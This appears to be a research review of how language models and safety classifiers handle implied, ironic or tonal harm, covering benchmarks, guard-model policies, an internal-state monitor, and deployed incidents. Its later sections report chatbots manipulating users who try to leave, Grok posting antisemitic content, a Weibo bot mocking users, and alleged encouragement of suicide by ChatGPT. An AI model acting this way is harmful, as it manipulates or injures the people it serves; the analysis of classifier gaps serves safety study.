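In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) tested whether adding a summary of Grice's theory of how hearers work out implied meaning to a model's instructions would help it answer 520 multiple-choice items. The summary improved every model they tested. The gain over the better of two ordinary prompts ranged from 3.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 9.6 for phi-4, both from 2024. Models improved most on irony, where GPT-4o rose to the human level.

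A long, scholarly prompt might help regardless of its content, so Sato and colleagues also tried unrelated theories, such as graph theory, and invented ones. In one invented theory, the meaning of a remark depends mainly on how far apart the speaker and listener are standing. None of these prompts did better than the summaries of real theories. But merely naming the distance theory often worked better than naming a real one. The small gains from naming a theory are therefore weak evidence that the model was applying that theory.

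GPT-4o failed some items under every prompt. In one, a teacher says of a pupil who did badly in her entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." The intended answer is that the pupil is not very clever. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 97% on irony items from the same collection, so the best models probably no longer have serious trouble with this kind of sarcastic insult.

Prompts that direct a model to the speaker's state of mind or intention seem to help weaker models most. In Cao and colleagues' tests, instructions to consider the speaker's state of mind raised Llama 3.3 70B's average score in English from 67% to 71% but lowered Gemini's from 93% to 92%. Arai and Ren raised GPT-5 Nano's score from 41% to 73% by guiding it through the question, the context and the speaker's intention, while larger models gained little or nothing. Such instructions may be most useful in small guard models, though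 none of these experiments measured whether they improve the detection of harm.

Letting a model reason for longer has mixed effects. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, varied how long 47 models reasoned before answering. With more reasoning, 30 of the 40 open models and GPT-5 interpreted "some" or "or" more literally. On a literal reading, "some students passed" doesn't imply that others failed. Models tended to get better at interpreting indirect answers and figurative language, which depend more on context. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 17.5 points higher on one set of indirect answers with reasoning on.

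Longer reasoning would probably help a classifier with the job reply, whose meaning depends on context. It could make the classifier worse at catching the insult in "Some of your paragraphs are readable", which implies that the others are not. The pattern has exceptions. DeepSeek-V4 interpreted "some" less literally when it reasoned, and whether reasoning made Claude models more or less literal depended on how the researchers asked the question.

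### From understanding an insult to flagging it

A model can understand that the job reply belittles the user and still label it safe. Its policy may prohibit only hate speech and threats, or its score for the reply may fall below the operator's threshold. A model may also infer the insult only when asked about hidden meanings, as GPT-3 did with dog whistles.

Poor detection scores alone can't distinguish these causes. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tests moderation models on subtle hostility that complies with written policies, and concludes that the models fail to detect it and need to reason better. But a model that approves a text that its policy allows may be following instructions, in which case better reasoning would not change the verdict unless the policy changed too.

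The evidence needed is an answer from the same model to two questions about the same replies. In one run, researchers would ask what each reply conveys about the user. In a separate run, so that the first question could not act as a hint, they would ask the model to apply its safety policy. Suppose that the results for 100 insulting replies were:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the insult | 45 | 40 |
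| Did not understand it | 5 | 10 |

The classifier in this invented example misses 50 of the 100 insults, but it interprets 40 of those 50 correctly. Training it to interpret irony could help with only the other ten. It also flags five insults that it doesn't interpret correctly, which suggests that it uses a shortcut that might also produce false alarms.

Researchers could look at the scores of the 40 replies to find out why the classifier passed them. If these replies score higher than harmless ones with similar wording, a lower threshold might catch them. If they score the same, researchers could add a sentence to the policy saying it covers implied insults and rerun the test. Each run would need to include the harmless replies as controls.

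A lower threshold also flags more harmless material. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that existing classifiers ranked hateful tweets near the top, but fully automated moderation would still either remove a lot of harmless material or miss much of the hate. On average, 38% of the tweets with the highest scores were offensive without attacking a protected group. A classifier can therefore rank tweets well and still have no threshold that works well.

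*RAGing Against Misogyny* comes close to the two-question design by treating detecting implied misogyny and explaining it as separate tasks. It also cites evidence that language models often produce such explanations by association instead of robust reasoning. Someone therefore has to check that an explanation identifies the right implication, not just that it mentions contempt for women.

The design is harder to apply to a guard model that can only output "safe" or "unsafe". Researchers could put the first question to the language model it was built from, but safety training may have changed what the guard model can infer. For a classifier that reasons in writing, they could use a method from Kou and colleagues, who cut off a model's reasoning at several points and made it answer immediately. Qwen3-8B interpreted "some" as "not all" in 52% of cases early in its reasoning and in 1% by the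 end. If a classifier first flagged the job reply and then changed its verdict to "safe", it would have already detected the insult, so the cause would be its later reasoning about the policy or the literal wording.

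## Safety classifiers tested on replies written by models

A guard model may recognise an insult but not flag it if its policy doesn't count insults as harm. Developers publish some of these policies, so anyone can check whether they mention tone. Measuring how well guard models handle subtle replies is harder, because the available tests mix contempt with other kinds of harm.

### What guard models are told to catch

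Llama Guard 4 comes with a fixed list of fourteen kinds of harm, which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives as violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections and code interpreter abuse. According to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b*, the list follows a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, with code interpreter abuse added. None of the category names refers to tone, sarcasm, emoji or coded speech.

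The category names describe what the harm is about, not how the writer conveys it. A coded attack on migrants could count as hate whatever words it uses. But neither the chatbot's reply about the job, "I'm sure they could use a laugh 🙂", nor the explicit version, "You'd be a joke of a candidate", obviously fits a category on the list.

A guard model may need to be told in its policy to look for contempt behind polite words. Similarly, GPT-3 explained far more dog whistles when the prompt asked for secret meanings. Whether a policy needs to mention tone is debatable, though, since a judge can apply a law against threats to veiled threats even if the law doesn't list them.

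Operators can add such a sentence, since Meta lets developers write their own category descriptions in the prompt. The model may not follow it, though, because it was trained on the original categories. An operator could test this by running the same sarcastic replies with and without the sentence.

gpt-oss-safeguard has no built-in list. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts it with "prebaked" models such as Llama Guard, which come with their own definitions. The developer therefore has to decide whether sarcasm counts. A developer who copies an existing list of categories will probably leave tone out without ever having considered it. OpenAI's separate moderation service covers harassing language towards any target, which could include a sneer at a user even without a word about sarcasm.

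### Two research rubrics that cover tone

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of how easily language models change their verdicts, includes a toxicity policy that covers implied harm. Its "implicit toxicity" category lists coded language, dog whistles, false claims and seemingly neutral statements that marginalise or harm specific groups. A separate category covers mockery and ridicule. Both categories cover only harm to groups, so neither would include a sneer at one job applicant.

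The same policy includes a five-point toxicity scale, with 5 the most toxic. It gives implicit stereotyping and ambiguous intent as examples of level 3, and explicit stereotypes as an example of level 4. An operator who blocked only levels 4 and 5 would let many implied stereotypes through, even if the model identified every one.

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, used a rubric that suits the job reply better. They applied it to FairBotBench, a collection of conversations between shopping chatbots and fictitious customers. The scale runs from 1 (most toxic) to 5 (polite). Level 1 covers insults, hate speech and threats. Level 2 covers a "derogatory or aggressive tone, sarcastic dismissals" and condescending phrasing. The target doesn't have to belong to any particular group, so the job reply would probably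 be rated 2.

However, the people who rated the replies used a longer guideline that does not mention sarcasm. Its level 2 covers derogatory or arrogant comments and a hostile undertone. One rater could reasonably put a sarcastic dismissal at level 2, but another might read it as a clumsy joke and put it at level 3 or 4.

Janusko and colleagues gave four open language models each version of the rating instructions and measured the models' agreement with the human ratings. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is below 0 when agreement is worse than chance. With the short rubric that mentions sarcasm, Qwen 3.5 9B scored −0.40 on toxicity and Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.54. With the longer guideline, they scored 0.76 and 0.64.

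In the longer guideline, 1 is worst and 5 is best, but a "toxicity" of 1 out of 5 sounds low to anyone who hasn't studied the levels. Llama was partly using the scale backwards, and reversing its ratings raised its agreement from −0.54 to 0.39. The Qwen models gave mostly 1s and 2s, so an operator who took their ratings at face value would have thought that the chatbot was constantly insulting its customers. These results therefore don't establish that mentioning sarcasm confused the models.

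Training also improved all four models' toxicity ratings. The researchers kept the short rubric, put 32 vectors in front of it, and trained those vectors on 9,615 rated replies. The larger Qwen model then agreed with the human raters more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did.

None of these scores measures how well a model detects sarcastic dismissals. The human toxicity ratings were mostly 4s and 5s, so nearly all the replies were polite or at worst slightly awkward. A model could agree closely with the raters while misjudging the few contemptuous replies. FairBotBench would be more useful for testing this if somebody added a few hundred sarcastic replies and reported their results separately.

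### How many harmful replies guard models miss in general

A guard model's failure to flag a harmful ironic reply is evidence that it struggles with irony only if it usually catches harmful replies. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared guard models on five sets of labelled replies, nearly 7,800 in all. The table shows each model's average recall and accuracy across the five sets, and its F1 scores on two of them, XSTest and SafeRLHF.

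| Guard model | Recall | Accuracy | F1, XSTest | F1, SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 53% | 76% | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| WildGuard | 72% | 83% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74% | 83% | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 80% | 84% | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 83% | 84% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Roblox Guard | 86% | 83% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Llama Guard 4 missed 47% of harmful replies of all kinds, so if it missed half of a set of ironic insults, that would be little evidence that irony was the cause. Roblox Guard missed only 14%. Missing half of the same insults would be more than three times its usual rate, which would strongly suggest that something about them made them hard to detect.

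These averages are only a rough guide, because results differ so much between test sets. Llama Guard 4's F1 was twice as high on XSTest as on SafeRLHF. To measure the effect of irony, researchers therefore need plain and ironic replies from the same source, as in SarcasTraps.

Differences in policy probably explain some of the misses. Switching Qwen3Guard from its loose setting to its strict one raised its recall by nine points.

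Roblox Guard caught 14 percentage points more of the harmful replies than WildGuard, but the two were about equally accurate overall, so Roblox Guard must have flagged more harmless replies. An operator would need to know whether those false alarms included friendly teasing before relying on Roblox Guard to detect tone.

Some guard models were better at catching harmful requests than harmful replies. WildGuard caught 90% of the requests in Liu and colleagues' comparison and Llama Guard 4 caught 64%, though these came from partly different test sets. An operator can often keep a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions by blocking the request, but that doesn't work when a chatbot belittles someone who asked an innocent question, because only the reply is harmful.

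Reasoning made little difference to the overall results. GuardReasoner writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues replaced these written reasons with a few internal steps that produce no text. In a controlled comparison at the largest model size, the F1 on replies was 0.812 with internal steps, 0.808 with further training with written reasons, and 0.799 with training to give only the verdict. Reasoning might matter more for irony, which depends on context, but these tests have no separate score for ironic replies.

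### Tests on subtly harmful replies

In 2023, five classifiers of the time missed between 58% and 97% of a model's indirectly worded toxic replies, as Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, reported. *AERIC* (2026) tested more recent guard models on two other collections of subtle harm:

- DiaSafety contains replies from conversations, 1,094 of them in the test set. Whether a reply is safe often depends on what it answers. To take an invented case, "Go for it!" is a good answer to someone who plans to take up running and a dangerous one to someone who plans to drive home drunk.
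- Harmful Advice has 550 replies that give advice. Each step can seem reasonable while the overall recommendation is unsafe. A reply of this kind might sympathise with a gambler's losses, praise his determination and suggest a loan to win the money back.

*AERIC* also introduced a monitor that uses a language model's internal states. The table gives AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a harmful reply above a harmless one.

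| System | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| WildGuard | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| New monitor, using Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| New monitor, using Gemma 4 E4B | 0.72 | 0.83 |

WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream did better than guessing on DiaSafety, but they ranked nearly a third of the pairs in the wrong order. Perspective, a much older system, did better on the implied hate in ToxiGen. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that harm in a conversation can be harder to detect than a hostile statement about a minority, even one without slurs.

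ShieldGemma did no better than chance on DiaSafety. On Harmful Advice, it tended to give the harmful replies lower scores than the harmless ones. The researchers ran it with four policies, covering dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit information, and used the highest of the four scores. Advice to take out an unwise loan does not clearly violate any of these policies. ShieldGemma's poor performance may therefore reflect the choice of policies more than an inability to recognise bad advice.

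The comparison is also a little unfair to WildGuard, which gave only yes-or-no verdicts. For such a classifier, AUROC is the average of the share of harmful replies it flags and the share of harmless replies it passes, so WildGuard's 0.69 on DiaSafety means these shares average 69%. A system with graded scores can also rank replies that would get the same verdict, which usually raises its AUROC. This may account for part of the other systems' advantage over WildGuard on Harmful Advice.

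The new monitor's lead on DiaSafety is small. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.69 to 0.75 for the version using Gemma and 0.65 to 0.71 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The version using Qwen3-8B scored slightly below Qwen3Guard-Stream on a second measure, which emphasises precision among the highest-scoring replies.

The researchers did not choose a threshold for these two datasets, so the results on them are not directly comparable with the recall of 53% to 86% in the previous table.

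### Using the model's internal states

Most guard models classify text after another model has written it. The monitor in *AERIC* instead uses numbers that the chatbot's own language model computes as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). These numbers are called hidden states. The monitor takes them from one of the model's later layers, compresses them to 128 numbers and calculates three scores:

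- The hazard score estimates whether harmful text is about to begin within the next 16 tokens.
- The support score estimates whether the reply is safe help, such as a calm answer to someone in distress.
- The drift score measures how the hidden state has moved away from the user's prompt. It is high when the movement resembles that of unsafe replies more than that of safe replies to the same prompt.

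The monitor combines the three scores, *f*, *c* and *r*, as *g* = *f* − *αc* + *βr*, where *α* and *β* are weights the researchers chose using development data. Evidence of safe help therefore lowers *g*. To smooth out sudden jumps, the monitor adds 30% of the newest value of *g* to 70% of the previous running score. It flags the reply if the running score reaches a threshold.

Each of the three scores is a weighted sum of 128 numbers plus a constant, so training only had to set 3 × 129 = 387 values. Because the language model computes the hidden states anyway, the monitor increased the average time to generate a reply by only 2.3%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which runs a separate model alongside the chatbot, increased it by 79%.

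The researchers trained the hazard score on explicitly harmful replies, yet the monitor had some success in detecting subtle harm. The hidden states for explicit and subtle harm therefore seem partly similar. But much of the success on Harmful Advice came from recognising safe replies. The hazard score alone had an AUROC of 0.69 there. Adding the support score raised it to 0.84, and then adding the drift score raised it to 0.86. On DiaSafety, the same additions raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.70 and then 0.71.

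This kind of monitor might have an advantage with irony. If an operator has told a chatbot to sneer at customers, the hidden states may carry traces of that instruction even when the reply sounds friendly. The tests on DiaSafety and Harmful Advice could not show this, because the language model was only processing existing replies from elsewhere and had no such instruction.

Checking a reply while the chatbot is still writing it also creates a problem when a later sentence would cancel an insult. If a monitor stopped the job reply before the chatbot praised the user's funny cover letter, she would see only the insult.

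The opposite problem could arise in a long reply that is insulting near the beginning. After ten more tokens, the score from the insulting part has only about 3% of its original weight (0.7¹⁰). Later hidden states may still reflect the insult, so the monitor might still detect it. But *AERIC* calculated its AUROC from the final running score, and it would be useful to know whether the highest score during the reply works better for brief sneers.

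### ToxiGen and GuardEval

ToxiGen is another common test of implied harm in text written by a model. It consists of statements about minority groups that GPT-3 wrote, and most of the statements contain no slurs. One judges a woman's character by how much of her skin she covers. The statements are isolated, so ToxiGen cannot test whether a classifier uses the user's question to interpret a reply.

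Janusko and colleagues used 940 ToxiGen texts to test whether training models on shopping conversations also helped them rate other text. Before training, three of the four models agreed with the human ratings less than expected by chance. All four improved after training. The best reached an alpha of 0.62 and came within one point of the human rating 78% of the time.

This could mean that the models had learned something general about toxicity from replies to shoppers, or that they had mainly learned which way the rating scale ran. The researchers had reversed ToxiGen's scale to match the one used in training, so a model that only stopped using the scale backwards would improve on both tests. Reversing each untrained model's ToxiGen ratings and comparing them with the trained model's ratings would show how much of the gain came from learning the scale's direction.

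GuardEval covers more kinds of harm. In *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) built it by merging existing datasets into 106 categories, including emotions, offensive language, and gender and racial bias. They fine-tuned a model, GGuard, on part of the collection. On replies, GGuard had a macro F1 (the average of each class's F1 score) of 0.79, while OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 3 both scored below 0.60.

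GGuard had learned GuardEval's definitions of harm during training and the other two had not, so some of the gap probably reflects differing definitions. Machlovi and colleagues argue that existing models struggle with implicit offensiveness, but a single score for all replies doesn't show how much of the gap comes from it. They also added no new human labels, so GuardEval inherits any disagreements between the datasets it combines. Its sources include BeaverTails and WildGuard data, which Liu and colleagues also used, so the two comparisons are not fully independent.

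### Separating tone from context and bad advice

A low score on these tests could reflect trouble with tone, missing or misused context, or a lack of knowledge. Liu and colleagues give an example of a lack of knowledge. A user asks whether a certain heart drug can be fatal, and the reply states that it is not. Their guard model marked the reply as harmless, and its explanation described it as "factual information without any negative implications". Detecting the harm required knowing that the statement was false, because the reply has no hidden meaning or hostile tone.

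Overall scores cannot separate such cases from insults. If all the harmful replies in a test are compared with the same harmless ones, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of harm, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose that a fifth of the harmful replies were contemptuous in tone and the rest were bad advice or replies that were dangerous in context. Two very different guard models could then have almost the same overall score:

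| | Contemptuous tone (20%) | Other harm (80%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model A | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Guard model B | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

In this invented example, model A is excellent at detecting contempt, while model B does no better than chance. WildGuard's score of 0.69 on DiaSafety could come from a classifier like either one. Reporting the score for each kind of harm would show which one WildGuard resembles, if the labels record which replies are harmful because of their tone.

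None of the comparisons described here changes only the tone of a reply. HatemojiCheck made this kind of comparison for hateful posts by pairing sentences with and without emoji. For replies, researchers could answer the same question with a plain insult and an ironic one, and have people check that both convey the same thing. Readers would also need to rate how belittling each version is, because students in experiments by Filik and colleagues expected sarcastic criticism to feel somewhat less bad than literal criticism. A guard model that gives the ironic version a slightly lower score might therefore be right.

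The results for 200 such pairs might look like this:

| | Ironic version flagged | Ironic version missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Plain version missed | 10 | 50 |

This guard model catches 140 of the plain insults (70%) and 100 of the ironic ones (50%). In 50 pairs it misses both versions, perhaps because its policy doesn't cover personal insults or its threshold is too high, so those pairs can't be used to measure the effect of irony. The evidence comes from the 60 pairs in which it catches only one version. If irony made no difference, it would catch only the plain version in about 30 of them and only the ironic version in the other 30. Instead, it catches only the plain version in 50 and only the ironic version in 10, which is far outside what chance would normally produce.

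Researchers would also need a comparison that changes only the emoji. Otherwise they could not tell whether a guard model had missed the irony in the wording or had taken a smiling emoji as a sign of kindness. As controls, they would need harmless replies with the same changes.

FairBotBench would be a practical starting point because it already contains customers' messages, polite replies and human ratings. Researchers could keep the messages, write a plain and an ironic dismissal for each, and use the original polite reply as a control. Under the existing rubric, a rater could put the plain dismissal at level 1 and the ironic one at level 2, so the threshold should cover both levels. If it covered only level 1, a guard model that followed the rubric perfectly would appear to miss every ironic reply.

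## Harmful tone in deployed chatbots

Tests of guard models can't show whether deployed chatbots write replies with a harmful tone. The evidence comes from an archive of users' screenshots, a company's explanation of a scandal, an audit of companion apps and a series of lawsuits. In each case it matters whether a classifier was checking the replies, what text it received, and whether the harm came from the tone or from content that would be harmful in any tone.

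### Comment Robert

Comment Robert is a chatbot run by the Chinese social media platform Weibo. It comments on randomly chosen posts, whether or not the users want a reply. It became popular in early 2024 and had 1.7 million followers by June 2025. People it has replied to share screenshots of its comments through a community called the Robert Victims Alliance, which has over 390,000 members.

*Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of Robert's comments. Someone posts that they hope to win a lottery for concert tickets, and Robert comments, "May every city on your music map be marked 'sold out'." This would be a generous wish for a musician about to go on tour, but for a fan without a ticket it is a wish for bad luck. A classifier that received only the comment could not tell the two meanings apart, as with the reply about the job, "I'm sure they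 could use a laugh 🙂".

Chen and colleagues collected more than 4,100 exchanges that users had submitted to the Alliance during 2024, and kept about 3,946 after extracting and cleaning the text. They split each one into the user's original post, Robert's comment and any reaction from the user. The reactions make this collection unusual, since sets of labelled posts seldom record how the target felt. Most of the exchanges concerned relationships, daily life and identity, or study and work. Many people were therefore writing about themselves when a chatbot they had not addressed replied, which may have made a flippant comment more hurtful.

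The researchers first measured sentiment with a tool from the Chinese company Baidu. Many users who started out sad or frustrated sounded more positive after a cheerful comment from Robert. But some who started out cheerful became angry or frustrated, after both supportive-sounding and dismissive comments.

They then scored Robert's comments with Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity service. The average scores for toxicity and insult were low. Finally, they read a sample of exchanges themselves, concentrating on those in which the user was upset, especially where Perspective's score was low. They found several kinds of harm in it, including:

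- Mocking praise. Robert repeatedly left exaggerated praise or irony under ordinary posts, and the users found this uncomfortable or took it as mockery.
- A joke about self-harm. A user complained that someone had confiscated some of their belongings. An earlier version of Robert answered that this was fine and jokingly suggested a way for the user to hurt themselves anyway.

Chen and colleagues call this "covert toxicity" and argue that current detectors rely on aggressive words and profanity. This explains the mocking praise well, but it fits the joke less well, because the joke refers to self-harm openly and only its tone is light. It is also unclear whether Perspective scores encouragement of self-harm at all. The joke's low score may therefore be due more to how Perspective defines harm than to how it handles humour. A guard model with a self-harm category, such as Llama Guard 4, might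 have caught the joke, but the researchers did not test one.

The low average is also weak evidence that Perspective missed anything, because an average will be low whenever most comments are harmless. If 5% of the comments scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.05, the average would be about 0.09 even if Perspective had picked out every harmful comment. The only evidence of misses comes from the exchanges the researchers read, and they do not report how many they read or how many they judged harmful. They looked for upset users and low scores, so any misses were likely to turn up in their sample. Estimating recall would require a random sample of Robert's comments, with readers deciding which were harmful before anyone looked at the scores.

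Users also decide what to send to the Alliance, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may favour extreme, funny or emotional exchanges. Not all submissions are complaints, though, and many users thank Robert or call it affectionate names such as "little radish head". The researchers add that their tools struggle with cultural references and informal Chinese. Unfamiliar slang may therefore explain some of the low scores, in which case a classifier trained on Weibo posts might perform better without being any better at recognising irony.

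Chen and colleagues ran Perspective on comments that Weibo had already published, and they don't describe any filter of Weibo's own, so it's unclear whether a filter in use at Weibo missed the self-harm joke or there was no filter. The study is good evidence that a popular chatbot has published comments that hurt people in pleasant words, and that Perspective gave some of them low scores. It doesn't estimate how often either happens.

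### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Some of its posts used a dog whistle, in this case a coded phrase that hints at Jews without naming them.

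xAI investigated by running experiments on Grok's instructions, including ablations, which means removing parts to see what changes. Its statement, which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, blames three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reply like a human and be engaging. The line that matters most here told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and to reflect that in its response. According to xAI, this made Grok give priority to matching earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over responding responsibly or refusing.

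xAI had stopped using the lines, but an update late on July 7 unexpectedly restored them for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then temporarily disabled the chatbot, removed the old code and promised to publish the new instructions.

This explanation comes from xAI, the company responsible for the posts. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* points out, xAI blames a faulty prompt and not the underlying language model. Czopek reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI had also told Grok in its public instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. She adds that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a role too. These causes are compatible, so the instruction to match tone may have been only one of several.

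A chatbot that matches a user's tone could produce hateful replies that are hard to recognise. Suppose someone posts an attack on a minority and asks a chatbot what it thinks, and the chatbot replies, "Couldn't have put it better myself." The reply is hateful only because it endorses the post. A classifier would have no reason to flag the reply if it saw nothing else, but could do so fairly easily if it received the whole thread.

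Much of what Grok posted was explicitly harmful. A classifier with a policy against hate should be able to catch praise for Hitler. The part of xAI's statement that Willison quotes doesn't mention a filter on Grok's replies. Perhaps no filter checked them, the filter's threshold was too high, or nobody acted on its flags. None of these would be a failure to interpret tone. It is more plausible that a filter would misread the coded phrase, but the open hatred around it would have been reason enough to stop the chatbot.

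Before an update goes live, a developer can run the chatbot on a few hundred hateful threads and read the replies, which is a simpler precaution than a classifier sensitive to tone. If xAI's explanation is correct, this test would probably have revealed the problem, because the old instructions affected how Grok responded to such threads.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or sources of emotional support. Their makers usually earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what these chatbots write when someone tries to leave.

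People often close an app without saying goodbye, but some say it first. The researchers found a goodbye in 23.2% of conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% on Flourish, a wellness app. The share was higher in longer conversations and exceeded half in the longest. So an app often gets a clear sign that a person is about to leave and can respond before they go.

For their audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 answers from each of six apps, and two of them judged every answer by hand:

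| App | Manipulative answers |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Without Flourish, the average is 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative answers suggested the user was leaving too soon. Others implied leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), or described holding the user back (13%). A few carried on as though the user had not said goodbye. Some answers used more than one tactic.

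No real person was trying to leave these chats, although the paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells". The chatbots' answers were real, so the audit is good evidence of what the apps wrote after a short chat, but it can't show how they treated someone who had used them every day for a year. The zero for Flourish is encouraging but not conclusive, since an app that manipulated users in 1% of goodbyes would still have about a one in eight chance of producing no examples in 200. No audit from 2026 appears to have repeated the test, and the apps may have changed since.

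The researchers then measured the effect on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, then had to say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages from the audit, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and either one of the same manipulative answers or a plainer neutral one, then rated how they would react. The table gives the average number of messages people in the first experiment sent after the answer. It also shows how inclined people in the second were to stop using such an app, on a scale with a midpoint of 50.

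| Answer to the goodbye | Further messages | Would stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something missed | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role play | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |

The hint was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It kept people longest, adding about 82 seconds on average, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. People rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it or hold the company legally liable. An operator who relied on complaints to find manipulative messages would probably miss this one.

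The hint made people more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more, so they do not seem to have stayed because they were having fun. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative message. In about three quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43% the person replied politely, often as if trying not to hurt the chatbot's feelings.

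Part of the effect is ordinary conversation, since people who hear that a friend has one more thing to say will normally ask what it is, whereas "Goodbye and take care" needs no answer. The paper's headline figure, an increase of "up to 14×", is so large partly because hardly anyone writes again after a neutral farewell. The absolute increase was between three and four messages. The researchers did not measure distress or ask whether people regretted staying. The experiments show that a friendly sentence can delay people who want to leave, but the lasting harm to a lonely person who receives such messages every night is unknown.

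De Freitas and colleagues did not test any classifier or report what filters the apps used. The pleading and the grabbed arm are explicit in the text, so a classifier could recognise them if its policy covered emotional pressure. No category name in Llama Guard 4's list clearly covers emotional pressure.

The hint is harder to judge even with a suitable policy. A classifier would need to see the user's goodbye to recognize that the chatbot was delaying her. It would also need to see what came next, because "before you go" is considerate if the chatbot then reminds her to take her medicine. A single exchange may never be enough to tell. But if a chatbot brings up something new in a sixth of its goodbyes, the pattern is hard to excuse. An operator could find it by collecting the replies to goodbyes and counting how many introduce a new subject, without deciding whether each one was sincere.

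### Shamblin v. OpenAI

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate from Texas, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that November, in a case that McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes as applying product liability law to a chatbot. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to end his life. (Anyone in the United States who is having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988, and many other countries have similar services.)

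The family's claim is partly about tone. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by one of the organisations representing them, alleges that OpenAI designed the model to respond with affection, flattery and empathy. It also alleges that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people he loved and then wrote at length about suicide in approving terms. CNN reviewed more than 70 pages of his messages with ChatGPT. According to a summary in NBC Palm Springs' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son's Suicide* (2025), the messages showed that ChatGPT repeatedly reinforced his suicidal thoughts, and it reportedly offered a crisis line only after four and a half hours.

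OpenAI expressed sympathy to the family and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise and respond to signs of distress, according to IBTimes UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide*. In February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered twelve lawsuits against OpenAI to proceed together, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The Shamblin case is part of that proceeding, which had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, 2026. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The cases were still pending in early December, and the claims about what ChatGPT did to Shamblin remain allegations.

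Even if the family wins, the verdict may not settle whether tone caused the harm. Their lawyers also allege that ChatGPT provided detailed instructions, which would be dangerous in any tone. A court could find OpenAI liable for the instructions, or for failing to warn users, without deciding what the chatbot's affectionate tone contributed. Suicide also rarely has a single cause. Shamblin's parents have said that he struggled with depression and isolation, and a transcript cannot show what he would have done if the replies had been less affectionate.

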